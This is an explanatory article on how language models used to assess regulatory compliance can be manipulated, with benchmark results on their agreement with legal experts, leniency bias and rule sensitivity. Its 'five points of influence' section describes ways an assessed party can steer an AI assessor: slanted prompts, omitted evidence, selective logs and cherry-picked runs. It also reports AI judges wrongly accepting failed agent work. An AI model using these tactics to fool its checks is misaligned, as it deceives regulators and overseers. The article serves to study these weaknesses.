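# Manipulation of language models used to assess compliance

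## How a language model assesses compliance, and who controls what it reads

A compliance assessment checks whether a document, product or practice meets a stated rule. For example, food inspectors check kitchens against hygiene law, and auditors check company accounts against accounting standards. Artificial intelligence now has its own rules, and the best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, such as software that filters job applications or scores borrowers, it must complete an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

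Companies, auditors and regulators have started to hand parts of compliance assessment to large language models, the programs that read and write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This leaves the assessment open to manipulation, because the party being assessed wants to pass and usually supplies most of the text the model reads.

The *assessor model* is the language model that judges whether something complies with a rule. The *assessed party* is the person, company or AI system being judged, and the *operator* is whoever runs the assessor model and writes its instructions. Sometimes the operator and the assessed party are the same company. The model outputs a *verdict*, which is either a pass or fail or a score for how likely compliance is. A *false pass* is a verdict that something complies when it does not, and a *false fail* is the reverse.

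### From a file to a verdict

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models and published the complete instructions they received. Each case concerned a fictional AI system and one article of the AI Act. The model received a single block of text containing its task, a short description of the system, the wording of the article, and an excerpt of technical documentation, which is the developer's own account of how it built and tested the system. The task was to score the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and to justify the score in 100 to 750 characters. The model had to judge by the cited article alone and disregard any passage in which the developer claimed to comply. The instructions ended by asking for scores that were "rigorous but fair". For comparison, people with legal training scored the same excerpts, and they could look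 things up, while the models had only the text they were given.

That block of text is a *prompt*, which is whatever someone gives a model to get a response. Operators often put the part that stays the same from case to case into a *system prompt*, which the model receives first and which users of the finished tool normally do not see. The *context* is all the text available to the model when it produces its answer, including the system prompt, the rule, the evidence and any conversation so far.

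A model's context has a maximum length. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) tested two models on a task from Germany's central bank, which has to decide from a bond's prospectus whether the bond can serve as collateral. A prospectus can run to hundreds of pages, but each model could take in 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, so the researchers could put entire prospectuses into the prompt. If a file is too long to fit, software has to select passages first, and any it leaves out do not affect the verdict.

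Having a language model grade a text against criteria is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. Developers use it heavily to grade the output of other models. Hamotskyi and colleagues, for example, used a separate model to compare the values their main models had extracted with the passages human annotators had marked, and to return a score and a reason for each. An assessor model applies the same technique with a legal or technical rule as the criterion.

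A model can help assess compliance without giving an overall score. In the central bank study, the models extracted facts such as the currency and the repayment amount and judged them against six separate criteria. Ordinary program code then passed a bond only if it met all six. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) had a model compare banks' prospectuses with capital rules and list the differences, but left human experts to decide whether each difference mattered. Their prompt, condensed in their *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, required a word-for-word extract from both texts for every finding, so that a supervisor could check each one against its source.

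In all of these designs, the model reads a description of the product rather than examining the product itself. That description may be accurate, selective or false. The model also receives instructions and evidence as text in one sequence, and has only labels and its training to tell them apart.

### Why the practice is spreading

Cost is the usual reason for automating compliance assessment. Marino and colleagues quote estimates that a compliance assessment of an AI system can take up to two and a half days and cost EUR 7,500, and that such assessments can account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI project. The estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so they give an order of magnitude at best. Marino and Lane (2026) also argue, in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, that developers change their systems so often that a manual assessment may be out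 of date as soon as the assessors finish it.

Finance has the best-documented uses. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports a survey of 42 financial authorities conducted early in 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 that already had it in use. Most of the tools in use did modest jobs such as drafting and summarising, while tools that judge a firm's documents against regulations were mostly still experiments or in development. One authority had built a tool in which a language model summarises payment firms' annual compliance reports by topic and grades each firm's level of compliance. Supervisors use the results to decide which firms to examine next and which should face enforcement. The trial by Perez-Cruz and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, covered ten of Europe's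 largest banks. The researchers want further testing against expert judgments before any supervisor adopts the method as routine.

Internal auditors are also adopting AI. Gartner (2026), a research firm, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar. It found that 93% of audit leaders reported using AI in some form, but only 30% used it for audit testing, the part of the job closest to what an assessor model does. Webinar attendees may well be keener on AI than their colleagues. The IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, surveyed 373 senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025, and 83% expected their teams to use more AI within a year.

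Automated tools for checking compliance with the EU AI Act are in demand, but few of them use language models yet. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two used AI, and most of the others were questionnaires. Researchers are building more capable tools. *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) presented a checker that combines a language model with a search of legal texts. Expert reviewers found it useful as a "pre-audit tool", though it was weaker on highly technical material.

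Many authorities are interested in using language models, but few rely on them heavily. Only one authority in Prenio's survey had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* covered a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The survey found that two in ten regulators reported "advanced AI adoption" and that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. If that gap persists, many assessed parties will have had more practice with language models than the officials who assess them.

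### A running example

Veldmark is a fictional company that sells credit-scoring software to banks. The AI Act treats the scoring of borrowers as high-risk, so Veldmark has to meet Article 14, on human oversight. The article requires a provider to design its system so that the people using it can understand its limits, disregard or override its recommendations, and interrupt it.

At a bank that uses Veldmark's software, a loan officer sees a score and a recommendation to approve or decline, but no reasons. The officer can override the recommendation only with a manager's approval. Nobody at the bank can halt the system; the bank has to write to Veldmark's support desk, which replies on the next working day. Veldmark's technical documentation, meanwhile, describes a process in which "qualified staff review every recommendation".

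Suppose a competent lawyer who knew all these facts would fail Veldmark, so any pass is a false pass. Veldmark's weaknesses are ordinary. Marino and colleagues had a model summarise their legal experts' comments on Article 14, and the recurring complaints were missing controls such as stop buttons, a lack of clear information about risks, and shifting responsibility for safety onto the user.

### Five points of influence

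The instructions are the first thing anyone can adjust. Whoever writes the prompt decides which rule text the model gets, how strict the model should be and what counts as a pass. A prompt might ask whether Veldmark's documentation describes measures for human oversight, or whether a loan officer can stop the system. The correct answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

Submitted evidence leaves more room for manipulation. Marino and colleagues interviewed six compliance experts, some of whom said that an assessment can be based mainly on a single technical document, and that the material in it may be compiled specially for the assessment. The document's writer can add reassuring language or text aimed at the model itself, but the simplest method is to leave something out. Marino and Lane warn that an automated inspector will pass a non-compliant system if it never receives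 the facts that would show the problem. If Veldmark's file omits the support desk, even a model that reads the file perfectly has little evidence for assessing that desk.

Many assessments also involve a follow-up conversation. The experts Marino and colleagues interviewed described a long back-and-forth between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, which *AIReg-Bench* reduces to a single exchange. In a conversation, each of the model's replies depends on everything earlier in the context, including the other side's objections. Veldmark's product manager may respond to a provisional fail with new facts or with mere insistence, and only the new facts should count.

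Machine-made records are the logs, test results and activity histories that software writes as it runs. *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for assessing language models under the AI Act, describes tools that save a record of each test run, a log and the individual outputs, which together contain the facts a reviewer needs. Somebody decided what the software would record, even though such records look more neutral than prose. For example, Veldmark's system might log all the overrides that managers approved but leave out those they refused. When the assessed party is itself an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence), the record may consist largely of the agent's own account of its work.

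Finally, an operator can choose which run to report, because a language model can give different answers to identical input. Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran every comparison five times with the same prompt and texts, and had 193 distinct findings after merging duplicates. Only 45 of these appeared in all five runs, and 56 appeared in just one. They ranked findings by how often they recurred and focused on the 79 that appeared in at least four runs. An operator with a stake in the result could instead file the run with the fewest findings, and the recipient could not tell from that report how many others had been discarded. How much the operator would gain is uncertain, because nobody has established how many of the one-off findings were real problems, and a list of differences leaves more room for variation than a pass or a fail.

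Who controls each of these points depends on who runs the assessment. In a self-assessment, Veldmark operates the model. Otherwise, Veldmark may pay an outside firm to run the assessment, or a regulator may run one on its own authority.

| Point of influence | Self-assessment | Paid outside assessor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Veldmark | The assessor, within a scope agreed with Veldmark | The regulator |
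| Submitted evidence | Veldmark | Veldmark, though the assessor can ask for more | Veldmark, though the regulator can often compel more |
| Follow-up conversation | Veldmark, on both sides | Shared: the assessor asks and Veldmark answers | Shared, if the regulator allows one |
| Machine-made records | Veldmark | Veldmark, unless the assessor runs its own tests | Veldmark, unless the regulator runs its own tests |
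| Choice of run | Veldmark | The assessor, though Veldmark may choose between assessors' reports | The regulator |

Self-assessment is common. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes two routes for high-risk systems, internal control by the provider and assessment by a third party. A credit-scoring company would ordinarily use internal control. Most of the public checkers that Tao and colleagues studied rely on the user's own answers about the system, and a lack of input validation was a recurring flaw.

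Bringing in an outsider removes Veldmark's control over the instructions and, largely, over the choice of run. It does much less to reduce Veldmark's control over evidence and records, which start with Veldmark in every column. It can even make matters worse, since Marino and Lane point out that an outside auditor or regulator may have less access to the system than its developer has. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic analysis of AI governance, treats a provider's auditability and the independent capacity to check it as separate quantities, because extra documents from a process that the provider controls need not amount to independent verification.

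The arrangements can also be combined. The payment firms' reports in Prenio's survey come from external auditors, so the regulator's model grades a text that a paid assessor wrote, partly from material the firm supplied. The regulator controls its own prompt and runs, but not what the firm gave the auditor or what the auditor wrote.

### Error, influence and manipulation

A false pass does not prove that anyone cheated. Models make honest errors, as people do. In the central bank study, the better of the two models was right about 91% of the bonds it passed, which means that roughly one pass in eleven was false, with nobody trying to mislead it. (About 71% of the annotated documents were eligible, so a checker that waved everything through would have been right 71% of the time.)

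People can also influence an assessment unintentionally. Veldmark's technical writer may copy the headings of Article 14 only because the company template has them. One legal expert in *AIReg-Bench*, who gave a document top marks for plausibility, remarked that its headings followed the legislation closely and made it easier to assess. If such headings also raise a model's compliance score, the writer has influenced the assessment without meaning to. Divided responsibility makes such influence easy to miss. At the institution *VERA* describes, engineers run the tests, while the model's owner and business managers approve the deployment. An engineer might rerun a test after a glitch and keep the cleaner result, and the manager who approves the deployment would not know.

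Deliberate manipulation is the same kind of act, done to get a pass. Internal auditors already have a word for the serious cases, which is fraud. *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, by the IIA and AuditBoard, quotes the profession's definition of it as "an intentional act characterized by deceit, concealment" and the like. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could "game" assessor models by manipulating their own documentation, though they did not test this.

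A change in the text moves a verdict by the same amount whatever the writer intended, and an experiment can measure that amount. Intent still matters for blame and for safeguards. A better model or a standard template may remove much of the honest error and accidental influence, but a supplier determined to pass can watch which checks the operator adds and work around them. Such a supplier could therefore obtain false passes more often than the error rate measured on honest documents would suggest.

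## How closely model verdicts match those of legal experts

To measure the effect of a manipulation, researchers need to know how often an assessor model is wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. For the EU AI Act, the most direct evidence comes from AIReg-Bench, a test in which Marino and colleagues compared ten language models with people trained in law.

### The documents and the experts

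Companies publish almost no technical documentation of the kind the Act requires, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write some. It first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Then, for each of five articles of the Act, it proposed subtle ways a system could breach that article. The articles cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, the model wrote 120 excerpts of documentation to match. The researchers steered a third of them toward compliance and the rest toward a breach.

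They also told the model not to invent breaches that consisted of lies or gaps in the documentation, and not to assert that a system complied. Each excerpt should therefore describe its system's faults fairly openly. A file like Veldmark's, written by a company that wants to pass, would probably be harder to judge.

Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored the excerpts. All of them listed regulation as a specialism and attended a training session on the Act beforehand. Three of them independently scored each excerpt from 1 to 5, spending about 20 minutes on it, and the researchers used the median (the middle score) as the answer for the models to match. Of the 360 individual scores, 141 were a 1 or 2 and 154 were a 4 or 5, so the test contained plenty of both good and bad systems. The experts also rated how closely the excerpts resembled real documentation, giving a median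 of 4 out of 5.

### Weighted kappa

The main measure of agreement in AIReg-Bench is *quadratically weighted kappa*. A simple count of matching scores has two faults: it treats a 2 in place of a 1 as no better than a 5 in place of a 1, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for both. It takes the gap between the two scores for each document, squares it, averages the squares, and compares the result with what chance would produce:

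weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every score on one side with every score on the other. Identical scores give a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose the experts give four documents the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two models score the same documents:

| Document | Experts | Model A | Model B |
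|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average squared gap | | 1 | 4 |
| Expected by chance | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.71 | −0.14 |

Model B agrees with the experts on three of the four documents but gives top marks to the worst one. That single gap of 4 counts as 16 once squared, which brings its kappa below zero. Model A never agrees with the experts but still gets 0.71 because it is always one point too high, so a model can have a respectable kappa even when it is consistently too generous. If a 4 counts as a pass, Model A also passes the third document, which the experts would fail.

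Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports on two human assessors who scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point of each other 96.7% of the time. Their kappa was 0.58 when the penalty for a disagreement grew in proportion to the gap between the scores, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap. Kappas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same weighting.

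### How the ten models did

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863, and o3 mini agreed least, at 0.624. Gemini matched the experts' median score exactly on 60% of excerpts and was within one point on all but 7 of the 120. The table shows Marino and colleagues' results for all ten models. A positive average gap means that a model gave higher scores than the experts on average.

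| Model | Weighted kappa | Average gap | Above the experts | Below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
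| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Legal training data did not make up for a weaker model. Two smaller models that their developers had tuned on legal text both did worse than o3 mini, at 0.596 and 0.183.

### When the experts disagree

The experts often disagreed among themselves. Marino and colleagues measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a related statistic that can handle more than two scorers and also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.651, which they call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one stricter by about 0.9 points on average and the other more lenient by 0.6. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786.

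The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which two of them scored 5 and the third scored 1. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be off by four points despite agreeing with one of the experts. "Accuracy" on this test means closeness to this panel's scores, and another panel would have produced different ones. Once a model agrees with the panel as closely as the experts agree with one another, a higher kappa is little evidence of better legal judgment. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act when the experts scored the excerpts, so there were no rulings to settle the hard cases.

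Alpha measures how well individual lawyers agree with each other, while each model's kappa measures its agreement with the lawyers' median, which smooths out individual quirks. Gemini's kappa of 0.863 therefore does not mean that it agrees with lawyers better than they agree with each other.

The *alternative annotator test* is a fairer comparison. It checks whether a model's scores are closer to the other experts' scores than those of the expert it would replace. On 60 excerpts scored by three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two of them, and the other seven models passed for none.

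### Leniency bias

Some models showed *leniency bias*, meaning they consistently gave higher compliance scores than human experts did. The clearest case was o3 mini, which scored above the expert median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. Marino and colleagues had worded the prompt to discourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to want, but the bias still appeared. On average, five of the ten models leaned toward passing and five toward failing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the strictest.

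A bias toward passing damages an audit more than random error of the same size. Suppose two assessors are each one point out on half of their cases, but the first errs equally in both directions and the second always errs upward. If the pass mark is 4, a document that deserves a 3 has a 25% chance of passing with the first assessor and a 50% chance with the second. The first also fails some documents that deserve a 4, and those companies will complain, which brings the errors to light. The second assessor's errors only raise scores, so no company has a reason to complain about them.

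Averaging repeated assessments does not remove a tilt either. Over many runs, the first assessor's average score for that document would settle at the correct 3, and the second's at 3.5. The most lenient expert on the panel had a tilt almost as large as o3 mini's, but a model's tilt is a bigger problem because it affects every assessment anyone runs on that model, not just one person's cases.

A consistent bias in a model's verdicts is also predictable, so a supplier can plan around it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on software agents that improve themselves using a model's grades, argues that an optimiser can exploit consistent errors but not random noise. If the model is lenient, slight manipulation may be enough to get a borderline product approved.

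A consistent bias is easier to correct than random error, if the operator knows about it. GPT-4o put the excerpts in nearly the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.842 against Gemini's 0.856, so much of its shortfall in kappa came from scoring everything too high. An operator could raise the pass mark to compensate. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh also reduced the bias, but worsened its agreement with the experts. To find the right correction, the operator needs a sample of similar cases that experts have already scored. A second model is a poor substitute because it may share the bias. GPT-4o and o3 mini agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, far better than o3 mini agreed with the experts.

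The sample also has to come from the same task, because a model's tilt can change between tasks. On AIReg-Bench, GPT-5 had almost no tilt. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) describes a simpler task, in which GPT-5 checked short company summaries for information from outside the supplied data. An ordinary program had found 79 summaries that named a category of data that was not in the input. GPT-5 flagged 14 of them, and none of the 220 clean ones. Anyone could verify these violations by looking, so expert disagreement cannot explain the misses.

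Leniency appears in other kinds of grading. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. They wrongly accepted failed work three times as often as they wrongly rejected good work, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) overrated the relevance of text passages, though less when they answered yes or no than when they used a graded scale. One exception is in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where a model that graded answers to legal questions wrongly failed 10.8% of them and wrongly passed only 0.9%.

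### Financial reports

A second test, in accounting, compared models with professional auditors. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) worked with the accounting firm PwC Germany to test six models in 2023. Each model received a requirement from an accounting standard and passages from a company's financial report, and had to decide whether the passages met the requirement. PwC auditors had already judged the same pairs, 100 of them under the international standards (IFRS) and 120 under German law. The researchers scored the models by F1, which falls when a model misses cases and when it raises false alarms. GPT-4 did best overall, averaging 72% on the international standards and 59% on the German ones.

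The PwC team most wanted to avoid false passes, so it singled out the open model Llama-2-70b, which caught 96% of the non-compliant IFRS items with its best prompt. But the auditors had marked 82 of the 100 items as non-compliant, so a checker that always answered "no" would have caught all of them. Its F1 score for that class would have been about 90%, compared with the model's 87.5%. Berger and colleagues were not confident that models without task-specific training could assess compliance reliably.

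Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with three models from 2025. They created 20,000 pairs by matching paragraphs of the international standards with passages from financial statements filed in Canada. Each model labelled the pairs "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". All three models agreed on 56% of the pairs, and no human checked those. Human analysts labelled 8,837 of the disputed pairs, which was nearly all of them.

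On the disputed pairs, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time and was correct on 18% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 74%, which is no better than answering "not applicable" every time. It recognised only 13% of the pairs the analysts had marked non-compliant, mostly because it judged the requirement did not apply. In an audit, that mistake has much the same effect as a false pass, since the requirement drops out of the assessment. A majority vote of the three models did worse than Gemini alone because GPT-4.1's bias towards "not complied" decided too many of the votes.

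These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary cases, because the researchers gave the analysts only the pairs on which the models had disagreed. The analysts found these pairs hard too, and their agreement (kappa) was just 0.39 on 161 pairs that all three labelled. Each label also applies only to a single passage, and a company may meet the requirement elsewhere in its report.

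### Results from newer models

The published AIReg-Bench results stop at models from 2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading ones. Newer models do well on questions about the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested systems on 110 open questions about it. GPT-5.5, with software that looked up relevant passages, met 95% of the marking criteria overall and met every criterion on 89% of the questions. A recurring fault among the tested systems was answering "not necessarily" when the experts wanted a clear "no".

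Judging whether a company's file meets the Act takes more than knowing what the Act requires. Sorting AI systems into the Act's risk categories is a little closer to that job, and *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. However, a language model wrote each scenario to fit a chosen category, so the scores measure how well the tested system recovered that category, without comparing its answers to expert verdicts.

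Other tests published in 2026 that compare verdicts give results in roughly the same range as AIReg-Bench. *EADC* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.79 between a model and a legal expert, based on only 36 responses. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), an open-weight model judged scenarios under a British consumer-protection rule with 0.74 accuracy before any manipulation.

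Agreement can vary widely from one question to another. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), researchers and a language model answered the same four questions about the privacy policies of 91 online shops. They agreed on 82% of the answers overall, but kappa ranged from 0.91 for the question on data retention to 0.31 for the one on copies of data. Some of the disagreements were due to mistakes by the researchers, who had often overlooked a statement in a long policy.

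Agreement may also depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the document. *BenGER* (2026) compared a model's grades with those of human graders on exercises in German law. Kappa for pass/fail decisions was 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.40 on solutions written by language models. The model also failed the alternative annotator test on the solutions written by language models. The samples were small, at 30 and 15 solutions. If the same gap exists in compliance work, agreement will fall as companies draft more of their documentation with AI. AIReg-Bench cannot show whether the gap exists there, because a language model wrote every excerpt.

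## Whether the verdict depends on the rule and on the reasons given

A model can agree with legal experts without applying the rule. Suppose non-compliant companies tend to write about "gaps" and "planned improvements", while compliant ones write about "established procedures". A model that relied on these phrases could judge most honest documents correctly, whatever rule the operator supplied. It would also be easy to manipulate, because a company can change its wording without changing its product.

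The documents in AIReg-Bench contain cues of this kind. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the benchmark's excerpts. The classifier was not given the AI Act, but it ranked a compliant excerpt and a non-compliant one correctly about 96% of the time. A high kappa on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the law. The ten models that Marino and colleagues tested may not have relied on the same cues, however, since the classifier learned from excerpts with expert labels and the models did not.

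Researchers test what a verdict depends on by changing one part of the prompt and leaving the rest alone. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a valid judge's verdict should stay the same after an irrelevant edit and change after a relevant one. Replacing a rule with its opposite is among the most relevant edits possible, so it should change the verdict.

### Rule sensitivity

*Rule sensitivity* is how often a verdict changes when someone removes, replaces or reverses the rule and leaves the case alone. The same research team measured it in *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), under the name "Output Compliance Sensitivity". They first asked each model for a verdict with the real rule in the prompt, then asked again after altering the rule in one of three ways:

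- **Deletion:** they left the rule blank.
- **Swap:** they substituted a rule from a different field, so that a data-protection case might arrive with a rule about cryptocurrency.
- **Negation:** they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", and skipped any rule that contained neither word.

A model's rule sensitivity is the share of tests in which its verdict changes, so a model that changes its verdict in 8 of 100 tests has a rule sensitivity of 8%.

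The cases came from OmniCompliance-100K, a collection whose labels come from regulatory enforcement records. The 20 domains used included EU data protection, the AI Act, money laundering and the content policies of Google and Reddit. The researchers took 200 cases from each domain, except for a small one from which they took 146. Half the cases in each domain were compliant where the data allowed. Five open-weight models each gave about 12,900 verdicts.

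| Model | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after negation | All tests | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
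| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Overall, verdicts changed in 1.3% to 9.4% of tests. Deleting the rule changed the accuracy of the four general-purpose models by less than four points, and two of them were slightly more accurate without it. Llama Guard's developers built it to filter harmful content, and the researchers had to put the regulations in a slot meant for its own safety categories. It returned "compliant" almost every time, so its low sensitivity probably comes from a poor fit with the task.

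A perfect assessor would not score 100% on this measure, because some of the changes to the rule leave no correct verdict. The models could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant", but neither is correct when the rule has been removed, and a rule on cryptocurrency usually has no bearing on a data-protection case. Negation comes closest to having a known right answer, because the negated rule forbids what the original required, though adding "not" to a legal sentence does not always reverse the outcome. The negation figures, between 6% and 13.5% for the general-purpose models, are therefore the most worrying in the table.

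A similar experiment outside regulation also found that verdicts often stayed the same when the rule changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for grading the replies. When the researchers reversed a criterion and kept the reply, the judge model reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for replies written by one model and 32% for those written by another.

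### Cases that need the rule

Models may show low rule sensitivity simply because many cases are easy. If a company promised to delete its customers' data and then sold it, most people would call that a violation without reading the regulation. Sadhu and colleagues tested this explanation by isolating "rule-necessary" cases, which a model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases out of 3,946. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% across the whole set. The researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when the answer depends on it, and that most of the cases can be decided from the facts alone.

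There is strong evidence that most cases are easy, but weaker evidence that models track the rule on the others. Negating the rule changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts on rule-necessary cases (31 to 53 cases per model), and a model that was following the text should have changed most of them. The selection method also lets in borderline cases, where almost any change to the prompt could flip the verdict. For the three smaller models, the published rates imply that deleting the rule corrected roughly as many verdicts as it made wrong, or more, as would be expected if deletion mostly flipped borderline cases. But for Llama-3.3-70B, deletion made 187 correct verdicts wrong and corrected only about 50, so the rule was helping that model.

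A better test uses cases that nobody could decide without the rule. In their audit of compliance detectors, Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of four such cases. One set concerns a bank that wants to apply simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500. The rule gives one balance limit for retail accounts and another for institutional accounts, and a second version of the rule swaps them.

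| Rule | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so neither one alone determines the answer. A model has to find the account type, look up its limit and compare the numbers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer immediately, it performed at chance and never got all four cases in a set right. When it could reason step by step, it solved about 74% of a sample of 40 sets.

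This affects how to interpret *Verdict Without the Rule*, which used the same model and required one-word answers. Its main prompt also cut every rule off after 300 characters, or about 50 words, so some models may not have been given the clause that decided the case. Both choices probably made the models look less sensitive to rules than they would be with the full text and room to reason.

Asking the models to pay more attention to the rule did not help. The researchers tried a prompt that contained the whole rule and told the model to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. On the cases with the most stable verdicts, no model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The two Llama models had little room to improve, since they were already right on about 92% of those cases, but copying a clause also takes much less reasoning than working out what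 it implies.

Rule sensitivity also depends on the material. Sadhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on ContractNLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a contract excerpt. The model's verdicts changed in 32% of tests, about four times as often as on the regulatory cases, and it was right 79% of the time, so it was not guessing. On a set of legal questions from LegalBench, its verdicts changed in 26% of tests, but its accuracy was no better than chance, and a guessing model can change its answer for no reason. An operator therefore cannot assume that a sensitivity figure measured on one kind of document applies to another. Measuring it again takes little work, because the test needs no expert verdicts.

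### Evidence from newer models

All five of these models came out in 2024, and none was among the most capable at the time. The study shows that a model can be about 90% accurate on a compliance benchmark even when its verdicts barely depend on the rule. It cannot show how often this happens with the models that companies would use today. Tests of newer models use related tasks, and their results are mixed.

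A strong model can fail to apply rules even when the prompt contains all of them. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 the full rules of a database and asked them whether each of 100 database states was legal. The models often caught the illegal states but also rejected legal ones, errors that would be false fails in a compliance assessment. Ordinary code derived from the same rules made no mistakes.

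Law that a model learned in training may also interfere with how it applies the rule it is given. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered every case correctly in two sets on settled contract law, but only 70% of the cases in a set of ten affected by a 2018 amendment in India. The tested systems' errors tended to follow the earlier law. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but operators checking products against recently amended rules should look for this mistake.

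Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, altered the facts of Chinese criminal cases instead of the rules. When an alteration meant that different statutes should apply, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer accordingly. When the researchers added misleading material with no legal bearing, the model kept exactly the same list of statutes only about 6% of the time. The measure is strict, since one added or dropped statute counts as a change, but the results suggest that a fairly recent model can react too little to relevant changes and far too much to irrelevant ones.

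A more reassuring result comes from *Judge AI* (2026), in which a GPT model decided simulated appeals against criminal convictions. Its decisions followed the precedent in the prompt and hardly changed when the researchers made the defendant more or less sympathetic. GPT-4.1 was less reliable in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated experiments first run on human judges. Asked which place's law should govern an accident, it followed the governing doctrine every time when the doctrine was a flexible standard and never when it was a fixed rule. The paper suggests that the model may have favoured the law of the place where both parties lived, whatever the doctrine required. If so, its decisions matched the standard only because the standard happened to point to the same law.

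### The same verdict for different reasons

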